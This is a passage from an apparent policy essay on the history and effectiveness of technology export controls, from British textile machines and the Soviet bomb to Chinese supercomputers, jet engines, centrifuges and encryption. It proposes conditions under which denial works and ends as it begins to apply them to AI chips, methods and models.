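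None of these figures measures how much the embargo delayed China. Lost American sales show that Chinese and other customers found other suppliers, which cost American exporters money and, if anything, suggests the restriction was failing.

### Why the controls weakened

According to Hwang and Weinstein, the satellite controls worked for a while because only a few places could supply what China wanted, but they lost most of their effect as satellites became a commodity.

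Pollpeter agrees about the outcome. He thinks American efforts probably slowed China without stopping it, and worked better in the short and medium term than in the long term. But he puts much more weight on what China did for itself, which export controls can't prevent. He argues that foreign help was necessary but would not have been enough on its own. The Chinese government set space goals 10 to 15 years ahead and paid for them, and four of the 16 national "megaprojects" in its science plan for 2006–2020 concerned space. From the 1990s the space programme put one person in charge of each project, recruited younger engineers and introduced systematic quality testing.

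The two explanations fit different parts of the record. Nigeria and Venezuela had no major space programmes, but they could buy communications satellites from China, as one would expect of a commodity. Those purchases did not teach either country to build satellites. Global navigation systems have never become a commodity, and Pollpeter's account fits them better. China bought a few critical parts abroad, and a persistent state programme developed the rest. A government should therefore worry most about other sellers if it wants to keep a rival from using a technology, but should look closely at the rival's own institutions if it wants to keep the rival from making it.

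Neither Hwang and Weinstein nor Pollpeter estimates the delay in years, and a confident estimate seems hard to make. Comparing China before and after 1999 doesn't isolate the effect of the controls, because its greatest successes and much of the planning and money that Pollpeter describes both came after the rules tightened. With free access to American suppliers, China could have bought better chips and perhaps built longer-lived satellites sooner. But it might also have kept buying American communications satellites and put less effort into the DFH-4. In 2020 Hoffner still listed the effect of the controls on China's pace as a subject for future research.

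One case also can't establish that permanent exclusion is impossible. China was an unusually determined rival with a growing economy, and a poorer or less patient country might have given up. The embargo was also mostly American, and European, Russian and Ukrainian suppliers kept selling. Pollpeter names weak enforcement and these suppliers' willingness to share as the main limits on what the embargo achieved. The history is therefore good evidence about what happens when one country restricts a technology that others are willing to supply, but much weaker evidence about an embargo that all the important suppliers join.

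## How long other denied technologies stayed out of reach

One case is too few to predict how a new restriction will turn out. A prediction needs a base rate, meaning how often and how soon other countries obtained technologies that someone tried to keep from them. For each case, the table near the end of this section gives the number of years between the start of the restriction and the target country's first working version. The country would have needed some of those years even without the restriction, so the number is only an upper limit on the delay.

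### British textile machines

In the eighteenth century Britain tried to keep its machines, and the people who understood them, at home. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists eight statutes on textiles alone between 1695 and 1786. Other acts covered metalworking, glass, pottery and paper-making. In 1799 Parliament banned recruiting coal miners for jobs abroad, as it already had for other skilled workers. But France kept hiring British workers and acquiring British machines, according to Routledge's *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*.

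In the most famous leak, Samuel Slater carried English cotton-spinning technology to America in his memory. He had worked his way up to overseer in an English mill that used Richard Arkwright's water frame, a water-powered spinning machine patented in 1769. Parliament had banned the export of cotton machinery in 1774. In 1789 Slater passed himself off as a farmer and sailed, and in December 1790 he started America's first lasting cotton-spinning mill, in Rhode Island. According to the National Park Service's *Lowell, Story of an Industrial City*, Americans had made several unsuccessful attempts at textile factories since independence. The ban may therefore have delayed them by some years, but hardly by the full sixteen between the 1774 act and Slater's mill.

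Around 1810 the United States had 61 cotton mills, but they only prepared and spun the cotton. Christopher Klein writes on the History channel's website that the American industry still lagged because British manufacturers had acquired the power loom, which wove the thread into cloth. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills in 1811 and secretly made detailed drawings. According to Macmillan's American history textbook, a mechanic named Paul Moody then copied the machines and improved their design. Lowell's factory was weaving by power in 1814, 29 years after the first British patent for such a loom. That gap overstates the ban's effect, because early power looms worked badly and Britain itself still wove most of its cotton by hand.

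Jeremy found that the policy became harder to enforce and more contradictory over time. Samuel Mearbeck, an emigrant who reached Boston with his cutlery tools, wrote home in 1817 that the customs officers there had asked how he got out of England without swearing a false oath. He answered with a line of satirical verse to the effect that whoever imposes an oath is responsible for it. Parliament let skilled workers leave from 1824 but kept controls on machinery until 1843, so between those years a British mechanic could legally go abroad and build a machine that his employer might not be allowed to export.

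### The atomic bomb

American officials forecast how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb, so we can compare their forecasts with what happened. General Leslie Groves had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs. On 29 November 1945 he told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that a country working in complete secrecy would probably need 15 to 20 years to get where the United States then stood, "more likely the latter". With a great deal of American, British and Swiss help, it might need five to seven years. He also believed that the United States could stay ahead "for all time to come" if both sides kept their secrets. When the chairman pressed him, Groves agreed that his figure was a guess and added that the true figure might be 40 or 50 years.

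The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, less than four years later. The historian Michael Gordin shows in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves gave three forecasts that autumn, and that the well-known figure of 20 years was the upper end of the longest one. In September Groves had suggested seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace, and in October five to 20. Physicists tended to be closer. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years in 1946, which pointed to 1951. Yet in September 1948, less than a year before the test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the probable date. Gordin observes that many people kept repeating "five years" as time passed, and often meant different things by it, such as a first test or a usable stockpile.

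Groves had good reasons for his pessimism about the Soviet programme. He knew how much industry a bomb required and that the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, then a secret. Gordin thinks these obstacles slowed the Soviet programme more than anything else. But Groves failed to allow for Stalin, who could force an impoverished economy to build the bomb, search Central Asia for uranium and take factories from Eastern Europe. Forecasting a delay requires estimating how much the rival is willing to sacrifice as well as how hard the technology is.

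Soviet spies helped too. The historian David Holloway believes that stolen secrets saved the programme months or even years, the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reported. According to a CIA history of the agency's failed forecast, the programme also benefited from published information, German scientists and the "incalculable advantage" of knowing that a bomb could work. Every country that follows a pioneer knows that the technology works, and export controls cannot take that knowledge away.

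Most of the four years between August 1945 and the first Soviet nuclear test was probably time that any country would have needed, rather than delay caused by American secrecy and control of uranium. The Manhattan Project took about three and a half years, and Gordin notes that no country has been faster since. At the same pace, a programme that began in earnest in August 1945 would have finished in early 1949, only about six months before the actual test. The comparison is crude, because Soviet physicists had started during the war and had the stolen information, so with plenty of uranium they might have finished sooner.

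### CoCom and Soviet computers

The longest earlier campaign of denial was the CoCom embargo on the Soviet bloc, which lasted from 1949 to 1994. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno find that it clearly failed to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a peer military rival. But the West kept a lead in advanced military technology, and they think the controls plausibly contributed. They cite Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology and judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

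CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members agreed on a short list of militarily important goods. During the détente of the 1970s, they granted thousands of exceptions a year. Under one exception, the Nixon administration let an American company sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve the guidance of its missiles. The Japanese company Toshiba at first refused to sell the Soviets the milling machines that later shaped quieter submarine propellers, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. When the United States tried to impose sanctions on European companies over a Soviet gas pipeline in the early 1980s, the companies' governments told them to carry out their contracts.

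The Soviet Union stole much of what it could not buy. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to obtain foreign technology, and a senior CIA official said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western items the Soviets had. The US Defense Department calculated that these efforts cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

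That figure is uncertain. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the same department's export control work, estimated that the controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. If he was right, the lead was no smaller in the 1980s than in the 1970s. The two estimates may cover different products, but they disagree too much for anyone to infer the effect of Soviet spying from the difference between two such estimates.

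Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, a Hoover Institution study, doubt that export controls did much to hold back Soviet technology. They report that even studies designed to measure such an effect found no substantial evidence of one. The United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, and the technology gap did not close. They conclude that the Soviet economy was the main cause of the gap.

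The gap's persistence is weak evidence by itself, because the embargo was only partly relaxed and American computing was advancing quickly throughout. Comparisons within the Soviet economy are more convincing. Hanson found that the chemical industry, which bought Western plants legally, came to depend on further imports instead of learning to design its own. Managers at one plant made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands, three turns and the direction. The armed forces were the embargo's main target, yet they innovated better than civilian industry because they had first claim on money, equipment and talented engineers. If the embargo had been the main cause of Soviet backwardness, one would expect the opposite pattern.

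Central planning better explains the Soviet lag. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing an unfamiliar process risked missing them. A stolen computer also came without the suppliers, technicians and spare parts that made it useful in the West. The Soviet Union chose to copy IBM's System/360 computers, which IBM had announced in 1964. Soviet-bloc factories began producing compatible machines around 1972, two years after IBM introduced the System/360's successor. The historian Chris Miller argues that copying guaranteed the Soviet Union would stay behind, because Western technology had advanced by the time Soviet engineers reproduced a production line.

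This explanation limits what we can learn from CoCom about other rivals. Levin and colleagues reason that if an economy can't turn imported technology into innovation, cutting off the imports won't change how fast it innovates. An embargo could therefore do more harm to an economy that learns well from imports, at least until that economy replaces them. Levin and colleagues think China has some of the Soviet Union's organisational problems, though less severely. Lind and Mastanduno consider Chinese companies far better at absorbing foreign technology, so they expect them to get around the controls. Both arguments imply that controls had little chance to show an effect on the Soviet Union.

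### Supercomputers, rockets and jet engines

In the late 1980s the United States refused India the Cray supercomputer it wanted and approved only a weaker model for weather forecasting. India founded a centre for advanced computing in 1988, and in 1991 the centre unveiled the PARAM 8000, which linked many ordinary processors to work on a problem together. The processors were British, so India did not need to make its own chips. The machine could do roughly a billion calculations a second, while the fastest American computers of that year exceeded ten billion.

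India has not caught up since. Goswami dates the American restrictions to the sanctions that followed India's nuclear tests of 1998, but India had already been building supercomputers for seven years by then, so his account starts the history too late. He reports that under a national programme begun in 2015, India has installed 37 supercomputers that together reach around 40 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), and that about half of their content is Indian. In 2016, China already had a single computer more than twice as fast as those 37 combined.

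That computer, Sunway TaihuLight, is this section's most striking example of denial failing. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department added four Chinese supercomputing institutions to the Entity List and refused to let Intel supply new processors for Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. In June 2016 TaihuLight took first place with processors designed in China. It ran at 93 petaflops, about five times as fast as the best American machine. Chinese engineers had been developing earlier versions of its processor for years, so the ban did not create it. Tianhe-2 received its upgrade about two years late, with Chinese chips instead of Intel's. China's National University of Defense Technology, which had built Tianhe-2, also kept obtaining Intel's Xeon processors despite the ban, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

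India waited much longer for cryogenic rocket engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen and help rockets carry heavy satellites to high orbits. In 1991 India's space agency agreed to buy these engines from Russia, along with the know-how to make them. The United States objected that the deal broke an international agreement on missile technology, and imposed sanctions in 1992. The next year Russia withdrew the know-how and offered finished rocket stages instead. India flew a rocket with a Russian stage in 2001. Its first flight with an Indian-made cryogenic stage failed in 2010, and the next succeeded in January 2014. If the original deal would have let India make the engines by the late 1990s, the delay was about fifteen years. As with Chinese satellites, the restriction did much more to keep India from making the technology than from using it.

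Goswami counts the Indian space programme as a success for self-reliance, but he concedes that working mostly alone raised costs and delayed results. The first American cryogenic engine flew in 1963, half a century before India's. But rockets still use updated versions of that American engine, so India's was far from obsolete.

China has trailed even longer in military jet engines. The United States and Western Europe stopped selling it arms in 1989. China's first modern domestic fighter engine, the WS-10, came into regular use around 2010. It was in roughly the same class as engines American fighters had used since the 1970s and 1980s. The newest American fighter, the F-22, had entered service in 2005 with a more advanced engine. Before the WS-10, China relied on Russian engines, and it kept buying them for years afterwards because its own were unreliable.

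The embargo can't explain most of this lag. In 1975 the British company Rolls-Royce had sold China a licence to build its Spey engine, with drawings and technical help. Chinese engineers assembled and tested a few within about five years, but couldn't produce the engine from Chinese parts until the early 2000s. Since China needed more than two decades to produce an engine independently even with the supplier's help, the embargo probably accounts for only a small part of the rest of the gap.

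### Uranium enrichment, the best candidate for lasting exclusion

More than eighty years after the first atomic bomb, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. If controls on technology have ever kept many countries out for good, nuclear weapons are the most likely example. One of the hardest steps in making them is enrichment, which means raising the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction from its natural level of below 1 percent. A gas centrifuge separates the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at very high speed, and a plant links many centrifuges so that each enriches the gas a little further.

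*The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) traces the attempt to keep gas centrifuge technology from spreading. In 1954 the Allied authorities in occupied West Germany, at Washington's urging, stopped a German firm from selling Brazil three small centrifuges. In 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to keep further centrifuge work secret. The head of the US Atomic Energy Commission doubted that this would succeed but thought it "worth trying". An estimate made earlier in 1960 by Union Carbide, a government contractor, supported his doubt. It found that an industrial country such as Sweden would need about five years to produce enriched uranium for weapons, a country like Brazil six and a half, and one like Egypt eight with an industrial country's help.

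Designs for uranium centrifuges stayed secret for about fifteen years. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands, took the designs home, and his organisation bought the parts through secret networks. Pakistan was enriching uranium by about 1978. Khan's network later supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the US State Department, questions whether Pakistan needed the theft. His paper *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examines the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concludes that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources. Many developing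 countries could now match those resources, because the machine that a bomb programme needs has stayed the same for half a century while ordinary engineering has improved almost everywhere. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

Kemp names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries that were stopped. He blames mainly their own politics, bureaucracy and culture, though he accepts that barriers to technology can make such weaknesses worse. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, when most of the equipment it had bought was still unassembled. War and inspections ended Iraq's in 1991. Countries such as Sweden and Italy developed centrifuges and chose not to build weapons. Kemp thinks that most states capable of building nuclear weapons don't because they value their ties with the United States and other countries, face no pressing threat,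 or have accepted that responsible states don't have them.

Other specialists give supply controls more credit. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit procurement, maintains that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges without buying from abroad. If so, tighter controls could have slowed them. But a country may buy parts abroad because it is quicker, so its purchases don't prove that it could never have made the parts itself. And Pakistan and North Korea built bombs despite the controls.

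On this evidence, controls delayed the less capable countries, while political restraint accounts for most of the lasting exclusion. The two are hard to separate completely, because a government deciding whether to build a bomb will consider how long it would take. A programme that needs twenty years and a smuggling network is easier to give up than one that needs five years. Supply controls can therefore encourage restraint even where they could not have held back a determined government.

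### Using the cases as a base rate

Times in the table run from the start of the restriction or, for a later invention, from when the leader introduced the technology. "Own version" means the target could make the technology or had assembled a working system itself, even if some parts came from abroad.

| Technology and target | Denied from | Own version | Years | Main route | The frontier by then |
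|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-spinning machines, United States | 1774 | 1790 | 16 | An emigrant's memory | Britain had invented the power loom |
| Power loom, United States | 1785 | 1814 | 29 | Secret drawings, then improvement | Britain still wove mostly by hand |
| Atomic bomb, Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Crash programme and spying | The United States had a growing stockpile |
| IBM-type computers, Soviet Union | 1964 | About 1972 | 8 | Copying | IBM had a newer series |
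| Supercomputer, India | About 1987 | 1991 | 4 | Many ordinary foreign chips | More than ten times faster |
| Supercomputer processors, China | 2015 | 2016 | 1 | Designs already under way | China had the fastest computer |
| Cryogenic rocket engine, India | 1992 | 2014 | 22 | Own development | Engines of the same type still in use |
| Modern fighter engine, China | 1989 | About 2010 | 21 | Own development, with Russian engines as a stopgap | A newer generation in service |
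| Uranium centrifuges, Pakistan | 1960 | About 1978 | 18 | Stolen designs and foreign parts | Better machines in Europe |
| Uranium centrifuges, Libya | 1960 | Never | – | Illicit purchases, then abandoned | Several countries had large plants |

Nine of the ten targets eventually acquired the technology, in a median of 16 years. These cases favour countries that succeeded, so they don't show that denial fails nine times in ten. Historians and journalists remember Slater and TaihuLight because they make good stories, while a country that looked at the cost and never started leaves almost nothing to write about. Even Kemp's much larger set covers only countries that had centrifuge programmes, so it doesn't show how many others the controls discouraged. The results also depend on which technology is chosen. The row on fighter engines would not have a date around 2010 if it were about matching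 the F-22's engine.

The list is also biased in the other direction, because governments rarely restrict a technology unless they think the target could use it. Many denied countries were therefore unusually capable or determined. The Libyan row is a better guide than the median for a poor country with few engineers. The Soviet bomb and the Chinese supercomputer are better guides for a rich country with a strong industry and a government ready to pay, although both countries had begun work before the restriction.

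How fast a technology changes also matters. Goswami suggests that slow-changing technologies, such as nuclear technology, are easier to deny for a long time. Kemp's evidence suggests the opposite, because a technology that stays the same gets easier to reproduce as ordinary industry improves. They are partly measuring different things. A restriction on a slow-changing technology may hold for decades, but once it fails the target country has nearly everything that matters, as India did with its rocket engine. If the technology changes quickly, the target country may have a copy within a few years and still be behind, as the Soviet Union was with its IBM-type computers. The table's last column is therefore useful alongside the number of years for predicting the result of a new restriction.

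## Which technologies can be closed off to a rival

Past cases show that a denied technology can stay out of reach for anything from one year to several decades. They don't tell us which result to expect for a technology that a government wants to restrict now. That depends on who makes the technology, how people learn to make it and who is trying to get it. A restriction is more likely to hold when:

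- only a few companies in a few countries can supply the technology
- the governments of those countries agree to withhold it
- buying the product does not teach anyone how to make it
- officials can see it change hands
- it is slow to become a commodity
- the target lacks skills, money or a large home market
- the frontier moves faster than the target learns

Importance is not on the list, because a technology can matter enormously and still be impossible to withhold. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a formula for deciding which goods and technologies deserve a government's attention:

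strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is how useful the asset is to the economy or the armed forces. The externality is the benefit or risk that companies and individual military services neglect because it falls on others. Nationalization is how far those effects stay inside one country instead of spreading to its rivals. Since the formula multiplies the three, a score near zero on any of them makes the product small. For example, every army needs machine guns, but they are so easy to obtain that national leaders don't have to worry about the supply.

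A high score means that a government should care about a technology, but the government may still be unable to keep others from having it. Ding and Dafoe count electricity as strategic from 1890 to 1920, when companies in several countries could build power stations and no government could have kept the technology to itself. Even a highly concentrated supply gives little control if the target can find a substitute. Ding and Dafoe also list nitrate, which Germany needed for explosives in the First World War and imported from Chile until the British navy stopped the shipments. Germany fought on for four years, partly because its chemists had learned to make nitrate from nitrogen in the air.

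### Few suppliers, and governments that agree

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why businesses tend to gather around a few hubs. Each new user makes a hub more useful to the next, and large operations are often cheaper than small ones. A government with legal authority over a hub can then deny it to others, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, so a bank that lost access had no comparable alternative. The oil market has no such hub because it has too many sellers.

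Authority over a hub is not enough without institutions that can use it. The US Treasury has an office that enforces financial sanctions. The European Union had SWIFT on its own territory but no equivalent office, and could act only when its members agreed unanimously.

One can check how concentrated a supply is by listing, for each step of production, every company able to make the item at the level that matters and which government can give it orders. Market share is a poor substitute for this list. Goswami suggests, as an illustration, that a coalition should control 70 percent of world capacity before it attempts full denial, but a determined buyer may need only a small part of the remaining 30 percent. Market power can also shrink once a country uses it. In 2010 China restricted exports to Japan of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Goswami reports that Japan developed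 recycling methods and alternative materials and reduced its dependence within five years.

Agreement is harder to observe, because governments can sign the same list and apply it differently. The best evidence is that they have refused sales that would have earned their own companies money. The group's rules matter too. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, decides by consensus, so any one government can block an addition to the list, including Russia, a founding member.

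In 1987 a panel of former officials, executives and academics argued in a draft that stringent controls help American security only where no other country has the technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. That seems too strict, since the United States does not make EUV machines but has still kept them from China with Dutch help.

Goswami combines concentration and agreement in a matrix with four boxes:

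| | Governments cooperate | Governments don't cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight control of supply** | "Iron Gate": nuclear technology | "Fragile Bloc": supercomputers for India |
| **Loose control of supply** | "Paper Wall": biotechnology | "Hollow Threat": encryption in the 1990s |

The matrix helps compare barriers, but it can't predict outcomes on its own, since India and Pakistan both got through the Iron Gate. Goswami therefore adds a second matrix, which compares the target's own research ability with its access to other partners.

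### Know-how that stays with its owner

The best-known argument for controlling knowledge instead of products is the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976). This Pentagon study is usually called the Bucy report, after task force leader J. Fred Bucy of the electronics company Texas Instruments. The task force examined airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and concluded that the United States kept its lead through detailed design and manufacturing know-how, and that controlling this know-how mattered more than anything else.

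The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how much they taught the receiver. The most effective included joint ventures, licences with extensive teaching, and factories that a supplier builds and hands over ready to run. The least effective included brochures, trade exhibits and the sale of products without detailed instructions. Methods that took more effort from the supplier ranked higher. In the best transfers, the receiver asks for information, applies it and comes back with more questions, often for several years. Taking a finished product apart rarely reveals how its maker currently designs and builds it.

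The report therefore recommended freeing most product sales, with two main exceptions. These were products with direct military significance and "keystone" equipment, the specialised machine that completes a production line when all the other machines are in general use. The first exception matters for AI chips because a rival that has the chips can use them without the know-how and machines needed to make them.

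The task force based its ranking on judgement and admitted that it was arbitrary. Many of its members were executives at companies that would gain from freer product sales. But the history of satellites and rocket engines supports the ranking, since China and India could use foreign products long before they could make their own.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that know-how has become much harder to copy. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's revolutionary Dreadnought. A century later, China was struggling to bring its fighter aircraft up to the American standard. The Gillis attribute the difference to complexity. Modern weapons have so many interacting parts that tiny faults can appear almost anywhere, and a single one may ruin a mission. In War on the Rocks, they give the example of software with 5.9 defects per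 1,000 lines, a relatively low rate. A fighter's software runs to millions of lines, and at that rate each million would contain 5,900 defects. Stolen designs don't give a rival's engineers the experience of finding and fixing these defects.

One can check this condition by seeing how long it took someone who already had the product, or even the drawings, to make their own.

### Transfers that officials can see

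Officials can enforce export rules only if they can detect violations. They can usually trace a large machine that needs regular service from its maker, but advice is much harder to trace. The Defense Science Board worried about American consultants who set up factories in communist countries and might not know that export law applied to them. It also put little trust in buyers' promises about how they would use a product, because sellers were responsible for reporting their own customers' violations.

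Farrell and Newman note that a government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it as well as block it. Where there is no hub, the main things to check are how many units change hands, how large they are and whether they stop working without service. The number of units matters because officials have limited time. In the mid-1970s the American licensing office received more than 200 applications a day, and the task force complained that the office gave routine product sales as much attention as the transfers that taught a rival most.

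### How fast the technology spreads and the rival learns

As a technology becomes a commodity, it gains too many suppliers to control. Early signs include new producers, falling prices, and export controls that start to cover ordinary goods. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports to China of computers above a certain theoretical speed. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, recalls a 1999 commercial in which tanks surrounded a "dangerous" Mac. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to keep raising the limit, and buyers could get around it by combining slower chips.

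The target's abilities matter as much as the technology. The Defense Science Board thought a country could absorb a technology well if it had a clear goal, enough money, competent people working directly on the technology, and industries able to supply parts and instruments. North Korea, Goswami's example of a country without these advantages, lacks the laboratories and trained people to make advanced chips and depends on smuggled old ones. A large home market also helps the target because its companies can sell inferior products there while they learn. An embargo can make this easier by removing their foreign competitors.

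The Defense Science Board thought controls worked best on fast-changing technologies, which Goswami considers the hardest to deny. Goswami asks whether the rival obtains the technology at all, whereas the Board wanted to preserve the American lead. When the leader moves quickly, whatever the rival learns is soon out of date.

The task force also distinguished breakthroughs from gradual improvements. It wanted to withhold every key element of a breakthrough, because few people understand one at first. It expected the gap in gradual improvements to narrow regardless of controls, because the rival benefits from both its own work and what has already spread. For these improvements, it recommended allowing a sale once the rival would soon reach the same level anyway.

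It helps to compare how long a rival takes to copy a technology with how long the leader takes to introduce the next generation. Soviet-bloc copies of IBM's System/360, for example, were out of date when they appeared because copying took longer than IBM needed to introduce a successor.

### When a lead needs no controls

Several of these conditions would keep a rival behind even without an embargo, such as when a technology is very hard to learn and the rival lacks skills. Sweden builds its own fighter aircraft and faces no American embargo, but its current fighters use engines of American design. If engines can be too complex for a rich country with access to Western suppliers to develop, export controls may explain little of China's long lag in engines.

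The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a reply to the Gillis, argues that governments need legal controls because the technical barriers are not high enough, and that without them companies would sell what rivals can't copy. The Defense Science Board's findings support this argument. In three of the four industries it studied, some companies, attracted by cash or exclusive access to a state-controlled market, had repeatedly sold know-how that their competitors kept secret. U.S. jet engine makers had been the exception, but the Board noted that a "recent incident" abroad showed the industry behaving like the others. It did not name the incident, though Rolls-Royce had agreed to license its Spey engine to China about two months before the report.

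Both arguments can be right, depending on what the rival could do with help. Controls add little delay if the rival can develop the technology alone, or if it couldn't learn to make it even with a good teacher. They should matter most when a technology is hard to invent but fairly easy to learn from someone who knows it. A high score on all seven conditions therefore predicts that the rival will lag, but the controls may not be the reason.

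Using a chokepoint can also weaken it. Farrell and Newman expect others to stay with an established hub only as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and each use of the hub as a weapon adds to the drawbacks. After the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone equipment, the Chinese government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. A chokepoint can weaken even if it is never used. The United States had kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that this possibility was enough to drive Europe, Russia and China to build or revive their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

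Farrell and Newman think American allies pose the greatest risk to American control, because they already have authority over important hubs or could build alternatives. Pressuring allies into joining an embargo may win their agreement at first but eventually make supply less concentrated.

Controls that interrupt the exchange of technical information among allies could slow the leader as well as the rival. In 1987 a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, argued that the West could keep its lead only by continuing to advance, and that this required Western countries to share technical information fully with one another.

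### Encryption and jet engines compared

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that American export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon for most of the 1990s, because officials did not want adversaries to communicate in secret. For several years, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, a length that allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a researcher in France took eight days to find one of these keys by trying the possibilities on a network of computers.

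Foreigners could get better encryption without American products. The methods were published mathematics, and Goswami notes that any competent programmer could turn them into software. PGP, an email encryption program that the American Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, used a cipher from Zurich. Copies spread abroad over the internet, bypassing customs. PGP's supporters also printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer. Faster American progress couldn't have preserved the lead for long either, because once a key is too long for any computer to guess, a longer one adds little.

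Jet engines are at the other extreme. In an engine's hot section, which is the combustion chamber and the turbine behind it, the gas is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades. Manufacturers cast the most advanced blades as single crystals of a nickel alloy, with fine cooling channels inside. The Defense Science Board found that the basic science was largely public and that the critical know-how lay in design and development. The blades must also be extremely reliable. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) notes that even a 0.1 percent probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine.

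In the table, 1 means that a condition holds, ½ that it partly holds and 0 that it doesn't.

| Condition | Encryption in the 1990s | Jet-engine hot sections, China after 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers in few countries | 0: capable programmers in many countries | 1: a handful of leading makers |
| Governments agree | ½: some allies had controls, many governments ignored them | ½: a Western embargo, but Russia sold engines |
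| Know-how stays behind | 0: published methods | 1: owning an engine teaches little about casting blades |
| Visible transfers | 0: copies sent over the internet | ½: engines are visible, drawings and advice less so |
| Slow to become a commodity | 0: free software within a few years | 1: still few producers after decades |
| Weak target | 0: needed only a few skilled people | ½: little experience, but money and a large air force |
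| Frontier outruns the target | 0: good encryption stays good enough | ½: a slow frontier, but a slow learner too |
| **Total** | **½ out of 7** | **5 out of 7** |

As these scores predict, controls on encryption failed quickly and China has lagged in engines for a long time. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States had largely dismantled the encryption controls by 2000. According to Lewis, American software companies had been losing ground to foreign ones, and came to dominate once the restrictions ended. The controls left foreign users of ordinary American software with weaker encryption, but a hostile government could write its own.

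Lewis counts the designs of military jet engine components among the few successes of American export controls, and attributes this to the controls' focus on know-how. China's lag in these engines is certainly long. In 2023 it was still flight-testing the WS-15, its counterpart to the American engine that entered service in 2005. But China also took decades to master the Spey engine, even though its licence included teaching, which the Defense Science Board ranked among the most effective forms of transfer. So the know-how test predicted the lag correctly, but controls probably caused less of it than Lewis implies.

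### Weights and hindsight

Adding up the scores gives all seven conditions equal weight, but some matter more than others. A rival needs only one capable supplier willing to teach it, so a zero for agreement between governments could outweigh high scores everywhere else. Some conditions also overlap. Jet engines score well on know-how and on slow spread for much the same reason, so the total counts their difficulty twice.

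Multiplying the scores, as Ding and Dafoe do with their three factors, would let a single weakness greatly lower the total, but it would also make the result depend too much on doubtful judgements. Jet engines would score 1/16, because four of their conditions only partly hold and each counts as a half. Changing any one of those halves to a zero would reduce the jet engine score to zero, the same as encryption.

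Hindsight is a more serious problem, because anyone who scores these two cases already knows how they ended. In 1945 General Groves would probably have given the atomic bomb a high score, since the United States and its partners controlled nearly all the known uranium. Judgements about a current case can differ within one study. Goswami writes that the chip controls on China seem to belong in his strongest box, but elsewhere places them in a fragile one because the allies have not cooperated smoothly. In a fairer trial of the test, several people would separately score a technology whose outcome is still unknown, and record the level of capability and the date they have in mind.

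## Machine learning: methods, people, data and trained models

In their CSET brief, Hwang and Weinstein accept that competition in AI gives reasons to want even a temporary delay, but they call decoupling "fundamentally limited" as a way to get one. As with satellites, they expect decoupling to be weak where many suppliers are interchangeable.

American controls concentrate on AI chips because they come from very few suppliers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain how chips differ from the other inputs. A chip is a physical object, so a seller can keep it from a buyer. Data, algorithms and trained models are files and ideas, which one developer can copy without taking anything from another. Some are still easier to withhold than others. A company can keep an unpublished method secret, and a company that sells access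 to a model can close a customer's account.

| Input | Who holds it | How it crosses borders | What could stop it | How fast it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Anyone who reads them | Papers and code online | Developers ceasing to publish | Days |
| Unpublished know-how | Staff of leading developers | Job changes, leaks, independent discovery | Company secrecy, limits on hiring | Months |
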